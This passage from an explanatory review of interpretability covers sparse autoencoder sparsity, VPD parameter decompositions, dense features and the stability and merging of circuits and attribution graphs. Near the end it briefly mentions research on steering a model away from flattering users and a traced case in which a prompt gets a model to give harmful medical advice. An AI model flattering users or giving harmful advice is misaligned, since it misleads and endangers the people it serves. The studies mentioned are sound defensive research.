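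In a larger test, the data had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE made of the correct features. Researchers often compare SAEs by their error at a given L0, which here would have led them to reject the correct SAE. Comparing VPD with transcoders at equal numbers of active parts could mislead them in the same way.

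Too high an L0 also mixed features but left many of them correct, while too low an L0 affected every feature. Raising L0 during training didn't fully repair the damage, as an SAE that went from an L0 of 2 to 11 still had many wrong features at the end. One that came down from 20 recovered the right ones.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, or whether there is a single one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measured how much the directions of an SAE's features overlap on average. Features overlap more when they mix in parts of the same neighbouring features, and on the artificial data the overlap was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of over 100 tasks in which a classifier sorts texts using only a few features.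 Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

The evidence for an L0 of 200 is weaker than the evidence from artificial data. For one layer of Gemma, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so researchers could use it to rule out very low values but not to find the best one. The right L0 also seems to depend on the feature. Some features looked cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, and others looked worse. In the 2024 study, features for first letters were clearest at an L0 of 25 to 100, although Chanin and colleagues warned against treating this as an optimum. A researcher who needs one clean feature may prefer a different SAE from one who needs a few features that work well together.

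### Giving VPD more room

If a method splits features merely because it has room to, a larger dictionary should produce more parts in use. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with VPD on their small language model. They trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times the capacity of their main run, or about 19,000 to 156,000 possible parts.

The number of live parts stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four. The number of important parts per token and the reconstruction error also stayed about the same. For comparison, the researchers trained per-layer transcoders and CLTs with 4,000 and 32,000 features. Nearly all of the transcoders' features were live at both sizes, so the number of live features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

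A part counted as live in this test if it was active at least once per million tokens. The main run's figure of 9,972 instead counts parts whose average importance exceeded one in a million, so comparing the two counts doesn't show whether the main run found more parts than the others.

Unlike transcoder training, VPD training uses random masks, which discourage splitting a part into many narrow copies, just as they rule out a lookup table.

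A method that overlooked rare mechanisms would also give a stable count, so stability doesn't prove that the parts are correct. Growth isn't always a fault either, since many of the extra features that Leask and colleagues found were new. Bushnaq and colleagues report that a separate check on the directions of their transcoders' features found splitting rather than new features. But the test covers one small model, with only two dictionary sizes for the transcoders. They say they have seen the same pattern for VPD or its predecessor in toy networks and an even smaller language model. A large model may contain many more rare mechanisms, and the number of live parts there might keep growing because the method is finding them.

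### Parts that are almost always active

Preferring few active parts means assuming that a network uses most of its parts rarely. Some parts don't fit this assumption, such as the two VPD parts that direct attention to recent tokens, which are important on nearly every token. Each adds almost 1 to the average number of important parts, but VPD keeps them because the output changes without them. So the pressure for few parts doesn't always remove a part that the network needs all the time, though VPD may still fail to separate several mechanisms within such a part.

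SAEs also have features that are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers have suspected that these are side effects of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on a late layer of Gemma-2-2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, counting a feature as dense if it was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They removed the directions spanned by the dense features from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left, and it had hardly any dense features. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, the new SAE had about as many dense features as before. This suggests that dense features come from something in the activations and not from training alone.

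Dense features often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature can't have a negative activity, so it takes two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. A VPD part can read either sign, so one is enough.

Sun and colleagues found plausible roles for many dense features. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, information the model may need at every position. Others promote words that start with a certain letter. Ablating one feature considerably changed the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions. The effect was much smaller when they froze the model's normalisation, which suggests that the model uses the feature's direction to control how confident its predictions are.

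Another group of dense features seems to change meaning between texts. In one text, a pair of features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one feature or the other, then asked a language model which topic the continuation resembled, given examples of each. For the pairs that steered best, the answer was unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. The features may have a general meaning that is hard to put into words. But if they mark whichever topic is current, the network does reuse them, and no fixed label will describe them.

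The retraining test shows that the activations contain a dense signal, but not that each dense feature functions as one unit in the model. Some dense features may just be an efficient way to reconstruct directions in which the activations vary a lot. The ablation results are better evidence that the model uses a particular feature.

### Narrow features and nested dictionaries

Narrow features can be real and useful. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. They don't consider this a problem, because both features are easy to identify and a researcher may want either the pair or a single feature for both. Leask and colleagues also recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is a good defence of SAEs as tools, but if the right features depend on the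 researcher's task, they can't also be a definitive list of the parts the network itself uses.

The defence is weaker for absorption, since few researchers would want a feature for "starts with S, except in the word short". Still, Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption might reveal which features form hierarchies. They also suggest that it could be detected with the help of a mismatch in the proof, where the general feature's encoder vector contains a negative amount of the specific property but its decoder vector doesn't.

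Nested dictionaries are designed to prevent the gap. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first features in the dictionary must reconstruct the activations both alone and together with the rest. Suppose the inner dictionary in the example above contains only the general feature. On the 10 per cent of inputs with both properties, its squared error is 1 if the general feature is active and 2 if it isn't. The gap therefore adds 0.1 to the average error, but it also saves 0.1 active features, which lowers the loss by 0.1λ if each active feature adds λ. When λ is below 1, absorption no longer lowers the total loss.

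However, the inner dictionary is a small SAE, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite earlier work in which SAEs with too few features mixed correlated ones, much as SAEs with too low an L0 do. In the nested example, too, the squared error summed over both dictionaries falls from 0.1 to about 0.086 if the general feature's direction includes a seventh of the specific feature's direction. Nesting can thus remove the reward for a gap in the general feature but still leave a smaller reward for mixing the two features.

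## Whether explanations of single inputs add up to an explanation of the network

Even with well-chosen parts, a researcher who explains one input after another ends up with a collection of explanations. To turn the collection into an explanation of the network, they have to pool the parts, and the pool must still give the right output on every input it came from. Bushnaq and colleagues state this as a condition on any two inputs. If the parts in S₁ explain input x₁ and the parts in S₂ explain x₂, then

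$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big), \qquad f\Big(x_2 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i\in S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_2 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)$$

Here f(x | θ) is the output of a network with weights θ on input x, θᵢ is part i, and the union S₁ ∪ S₂ contains every part that is in either set. If the condition holds, researchers can combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of narrow abilities, such as closing brackets, and combine those into broader explanations until they cover the whole network.

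### A network with one weight

Parts can sum to the network's weights and still fail this condition. Take a network that multiplies its input by a single weight of 2. Give the inputs 1 and 3 a part each, both equal to 2, and add a leftover part of −2 so that the sum is right:

| Parts kept | Weight | Output on 1 | Output on 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Only the part for input 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
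| Only the part for input 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Both parts, without the leftover | 4 | 4 | 12 |

A network with a single weight of 2 can be split into a part of 2 for each of two inputs and a leftover of −2. Each part gives the correct output for its input, but adding the two parts gives a weight of 4, which doubles the output. The leftover would correct this, but neither explanation includes it. The error grows with the number of inputs, and with 1,000 inputs the parts add up to 2,000 and the leftover is −1,998.

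VPD's requirement that unimportant parts can be removed in any combination rules out this decomposition. On input 1, the part for input 3 and the leftover both count as unimportant. If they have strengths r and s between 0 and 1, the weight is 2 + 2r − 2s, which can be anything from 0 to 4 and is correct only if r equals s. The decomposition would meet the requirement if all three parts counted as important on both inputs. But a single part of 2 would also meet it with one active part instead of three, so the pressure for few active parts favours the single part, whose explanations of the two inputs can be pooled.

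The same reasoning works for any network. On x₁, the union contains only the parts in S₁ and some parts that are unimportant on x₁, so it is one of the combinations that the requirement covers. This is true however many explanations a researcher pools. Errors don't build up, because the requirement compares every combination directly with the original network. VPD has a leftover too, the difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. Its importance is always 0, so it has to be removable like any other unimportant part.

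### How far VPD meets the requirement

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their decomposition of a small language model by searching for the most damaging strengths that the masks allow. They measured the result by KL divergence, which is 0 if two models give every token the same probability and grows as their predictions move apart:

| Steps of search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
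| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At a divergence of 0.83, the masked model gives likely tokens a little under half the probability that the original does, on a geometric average, and its text isn't complete nonsense. At 3.84, it gives them about 2 per cent of the original's probability. Guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model is far worse than guessing. In training, the search took only three steps per batch, although it carried its results over between batches.

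The decomposition therefore fails the strict requirement by a wide margin. Pooling explanations may not fail as badly, because the worst strengths a search can find need not resemble any pool. The model did much better with random strengths, and with all the parts in place it predicted text almost as well as the original. The largest possible pool is therefore nearly right, but it is unclear how well pools between a single input and all inputs work, such as one made from every input that involves brackets. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest directing the search towards sums of parts that are important on other inputs in the same batch, which would test such pools more directly. They call their current search method relatively primitive and expect decompositions could become substantially more robust.

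### Why full robustness would be too strict

A decomposition whose explanations stayed accurate no matter which unused circuits a search removed wouldn't be ideal either. In superposition, the circuits that a network isn't using on an input still add a little interference. Suppose that 10,000 unused circuits each add or subtract 0.001. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 0.1, too small to change the answer. But a search could remove the negative contributions and keep the positive ones, leaving a total of about 5, which could change it. To pass such a test, a decomposition would have to count nearly all 10,000 circuits as important on every input, so none of its explanations would be short.

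People who edit a model are unlikely to remove exactly the wrong set of parts. To erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, they would remove the same parts on every input, and the edited model should behave as before on other subjects. Even if the removal lined up with the interference on one text, it would be unlikely to do so on many others. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make all the texts in an evaluation batch share one mask. The search must then find strengths that do damage on many texts at once, which is easier if the decomposition has a systematic flaw than if there is only random interference.

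The divergences in the table come from this shared mask, so they can't be due to fitting each text separately. But the model has 38,912 possible parts and the batch had only 128 texts, so a long search might still exploit the interference on those particular texts. Trying the same mask on new texts would help check this, because a systematic flaw should do similar damage there, while interference should mostly average out.

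The test is also stricter than necessary because VPD's parts are single rank-one matrices, and several of them may belong to one mechanism. The search can remove some of a mechanism's parts and keep the rest, even if no researcher would want to.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how robust explanations must be before researchers can combine them, or whether their own decomposition is robust enough. They suggest deciding this based on which ablations people will want to perform and which inputs people care about. They also say that the unused circuits are slightly involved in the output, so an explanation that omits them is mostly but not completely faithful. They think a much shorter description is usually worth a little lost accuracy in very rare cases.

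Cao and colleagues are less sure that the requirement is useful. When they trained VPD without it and without the loss that makes the parts sum to the weights, the parts became easier to interpret in two of their models, but they also became slightly less diverse and less suitable for editing the weights. Cao and colleagues say it isn't clear that parts removable in any combination can be obtained, or that they would help with anything besides editing. Such parts could help with pooling, because with neither loss, nothing in the training stops readable parts from doubling up as they do in the one-weight network.

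### Six parts or 150

The choice of test matters even for a single prompt. Given "The princess lost", the small language model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest parts that would still predict it. When they checked the output only with each part at a strength equal to its importance, they needed six parts. When they also required the prediction to survive random and worst-case strengths, they needed 150. The probability of "her" under each kind of mask was:

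| Parts | Strengths equal to importances | Random strengths | Worst-case strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and the other responds to the verb and promotes a pronoun. Both paths are easy to read and are also prominent in the larger graph. But the six parts produce a more confident prediction than the full model does, because they leave out the computation that favours other words. Even the 150 parts seem incomplete, since the worst-case strengths lower the probability below the model's.

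The explanation of a similar prompt about a prince, where the model predicts "his", needed 160 parts. Of these, 95 were also in the princess graph at the same positions, so the two explanations together contain 215 distinct parts rather than 310. The shared parts include those in the path for the verb but not those that carry the information "female". Two such similar prompts are too few to show how quickly the number of distinct parts would grow over a whole language.

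The small graphs combine less well. Six parts were also enough for the prince prompt, but with only those six, the model predicts "his" on the princess prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues think the model may predict a male pronoun unless other parts counteract this. To meet the union condition, the two small sets together would have to give "her" on the princess prompt and "his" on the prince prompt, but the method used to find them doesn't ensure this.

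An ablation inside a graph can be misleading for the same reason. Given "< u , v", the full model correctly closes the bracket with ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention parts at the last position lowers this to 0.015. When the researchers removed such parts from a graph of 158 parts, with everything outside it switched off, the probability stayed near 1. When they gave the parts outside the graph worst-case strengths instead, it fell to 0.021. Bushnaq and colleagues believe this problem affects a large share of published circuits, because researchers usually test a circuit with everything else removed.

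### Circuits from different samples of prompts

Researchers usually find a task circuit by running a model on a sample of prompts and keeping the connections that seem to matter most. If the circuit describes how the model does the task, another sample from the same source should give much the same circuit.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured how much circuits change across bootstrap samples, which are drawn at random from the original prompts with repeats allowed. It compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, about what two circuits of 100 connections would have if they shared 72. Agreement was lower in larger models. The bootstrap circuits also matched the full model's behaviour less well than circuits from other kinds of resampling. Circuits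 changed somewhat less when the meaning or wording of the prompts shifted, so the general mechanism may be more stable than the list of connections.

Some of the disagreement comes from the method used to score connections. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method called CEAP and compares it with the usual one on four language models and three tasks, using four separate samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. The circuits CEAP found varied less across samples and were about as faithful as those found by the usual method. But sentences built from different templates activated distinct circuits, even within one task, and the researchers recommend tracing each template separately. Better estimates won't merge those circuits into one, so a description of the task has to include several circuits and specify when the model uses each.

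Another approach is to keep only the connections or components that recur. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search on altered versions of the data, includes a component only if it turns up often enough, and otherwise makes no claim about it. On ImageNet, a standard photograph dataset, circuits from different random seeds overlapped by 0.97 on average. They are stable by design, because the method drops borderline components. This helps identify reliable components, but the model may still use those that were too uncertain to include.

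A circuit can be useful for steering even if its connections change with the examples used to find it. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits of SAE features to steer Gemma-2-2B away from toxic text and from flattering the user. Circuits found from two different samples of examples had connections with a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for flattery. But the steering directions computed from those circuits were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, because each direction is an average over many features and changes little when a few connections differ. The differences between the circuits therefore matter little for steering, but the two samples still give different answers about which connections the model uses.

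### Merging graphs

Features rarely appear at the same token positions in the attribution graphs of two prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) deals with this by adding up a feature's scores over all positions in a prompt and then combining them over several phrasings of the same fact. It discards any feature whose effect is positive in some phrasings and negative in others. If Φₚ is the feature's score on prompt p, and m is the number of prompts, the combined score is

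$$\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p}\Phi_p^{\,\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

The choice of ρ determines which features count as important. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, while another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Both average 1. With ρ = ½ the combined scores are 1 and 0.25, so the recurring feature ranks higher, and with ρ = 2 they are 1 and 2, so the feature with the single strong effect does. *Circuit-Diff* reports scores for both values of ρ. Recurrence seems the better guide for describing the whole network, but relying on it would hide a feature that handles a rare phrasing alone.

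Signed influences can also cancel when added up. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating model, merges a feature's nodes across positions because a graph can have around 10,000 nodes. A source that contributes 3 at one position and −3 at another has a total of 0. A search on merged nodes would miss this source, so *DifFRACT* searches first and merges afterwards. The merged arrow still has a weight of 0, so the source's effects are visible only at the separate positions.

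Researchers also group features that do similar work, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) attempts to automate this. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe each neuron by which input words it depends on and which output words it promotes. They compare each pair of neurons on every prompt where both appear in the circuit, average the results, and group the most similar neurons. On questions about state capitals, a language model's descriptions of these groups predicted the groups' output effects better than human descriptions did, and their input effects about as well.

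In this scheme, two neurons that never appear on the same prompt get a similarity of 0, even if they do the same job on different prompts. They can be grouped together only through other neurons that resemble both. Narrow features often divide a job this way. For example, no single feature was active on all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during". Arora and colleagues write that it has not been investigated whether a circuit allows conclusions about other outputs.

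All of these methods assume that the graphs draw on the same dictionary of parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD from different random seeds and matched each part to its closest counterpart, the vectors that the parts write had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.13 for untrained parts. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81 and CLTs reached 0.61, but both scored lower than VPD when trained on the model's final output. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, explanations may fit together within one decomposition but not with explanations from another.

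### Why an attribution graph can't compute the output

Even if merging worked and produced one graph with every part and every arrow, a researcher couldn't use it to compute the network's output. Each arrow carries only a single number, and the computation requires the function that determines each node's value from its inputs. A graph that includes these functions is a computational graph, and Bushnaq and colleagues write that their own attribution graphs fall short of being one.

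They calculate the influence of a source s on a target t as

$$\text{attr}(s \to t) = \Big(\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\Big)^{*} a_s\, g_s$$

where a is a part's activity, g is its importance, and the star means that only the direct effect counts. The derivative is the slope of a curve at one point, so it can be a poor guide to what happens further along the curve.

For example, suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and one source alone raises the first token's score to 10 above the second's. The first token then gets 99.995 per cent of the attention. The softmax curve is almost flat there, so the source's calculated influence is only about 0.0005, even if the source has an importance of 1. But removing the source would cut the first token's share to 50 per cent.

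The local replacement model behind a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph reproduces the original model's output on its own prompt, but only with attention patterns and error corrections copied from the original model. Researchers have to run the original model again to get these for each new prompt. Merging graphs doesn't show how to compute them from the input. If a source node's influence is 0.6 on one prompt and 0 on another, the average of 0.3 doesn't show what caused the difference.

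To build a computational graph, researchers would have to describe how parts combine at every nonlinearity. Bushnaq and colleagues have started to measure this in their model's MLPs. Their early results, which they consider far from definitive, suggest that the parts interact more simply than they might have. The team speculates that the removal requirement helps keep the interactions simple, since parts that interact strongly are hard to remove separately.

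### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Even a description that computes outputs may be right only on the kind of input used to build it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on tasks with a known structure, such as balanced brackets and code completion. They then simplified the models with standard tools, including clustering and reducing the number of dimensions. The simplified models consistently matched the originals more closely on familiar data than on data that tested whether a model had learned the general rule.

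In some cases, the original model handled the new data and the simplified one failed. In others, the simplified model did better, which is also a failure of explanation, because someone relying on the simplified model would expect the original to succeed where it doesn't. The six parts for the princess prompt are misleading in a similar way, because they make the model look more certain than it is.

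These experiments used different simplifications from today's sparse features, so the size of the gap may be different for sparse features. But the same failure can still occur when the union condition holds, because the condition covers only inputs that researchers have already explained. A pool that is right on all of those inputs may lack a part that the network uses only on a new kind of input.

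### When the question is about one output

Some questions can be answered without combining explanations of many inputs. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks, from the goal of understanding a model completely. A researcher who wants to know why a model gave one answer can trace that answer and test the result by intervening on the model. For example, replacing Texas features with California ones in Haiku showed that the model had used an intermediate step on that prompt, regardless of what it does on others.

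Explanations of single prompts can also help researchers find behavior worth studying. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a language model to label and rate graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia passages. People then reviewed the ten most promising graphs and found two interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it named a fork of the Flathead River, which suggests that it had planned ahead. Such a result is useful even if the graphs never add up to an explanation of the whole network.

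A local explanation still has to be right about its own input. Six parts are enough to produce "her", but an explanation of why the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 and not 0.9 must also include the parts that make other words more likely.

Many practical questions also concern more than one input. Arora and colleagues traced a case in which a prompt gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. They found groups of neurons that were responsible and could use them to steer the model. This explains what went wrong on the prompts they studied. To find out whether switching off those neurons would prevent harmful advice in general, or damage harmless answers, a developer has to test them on other prompts.
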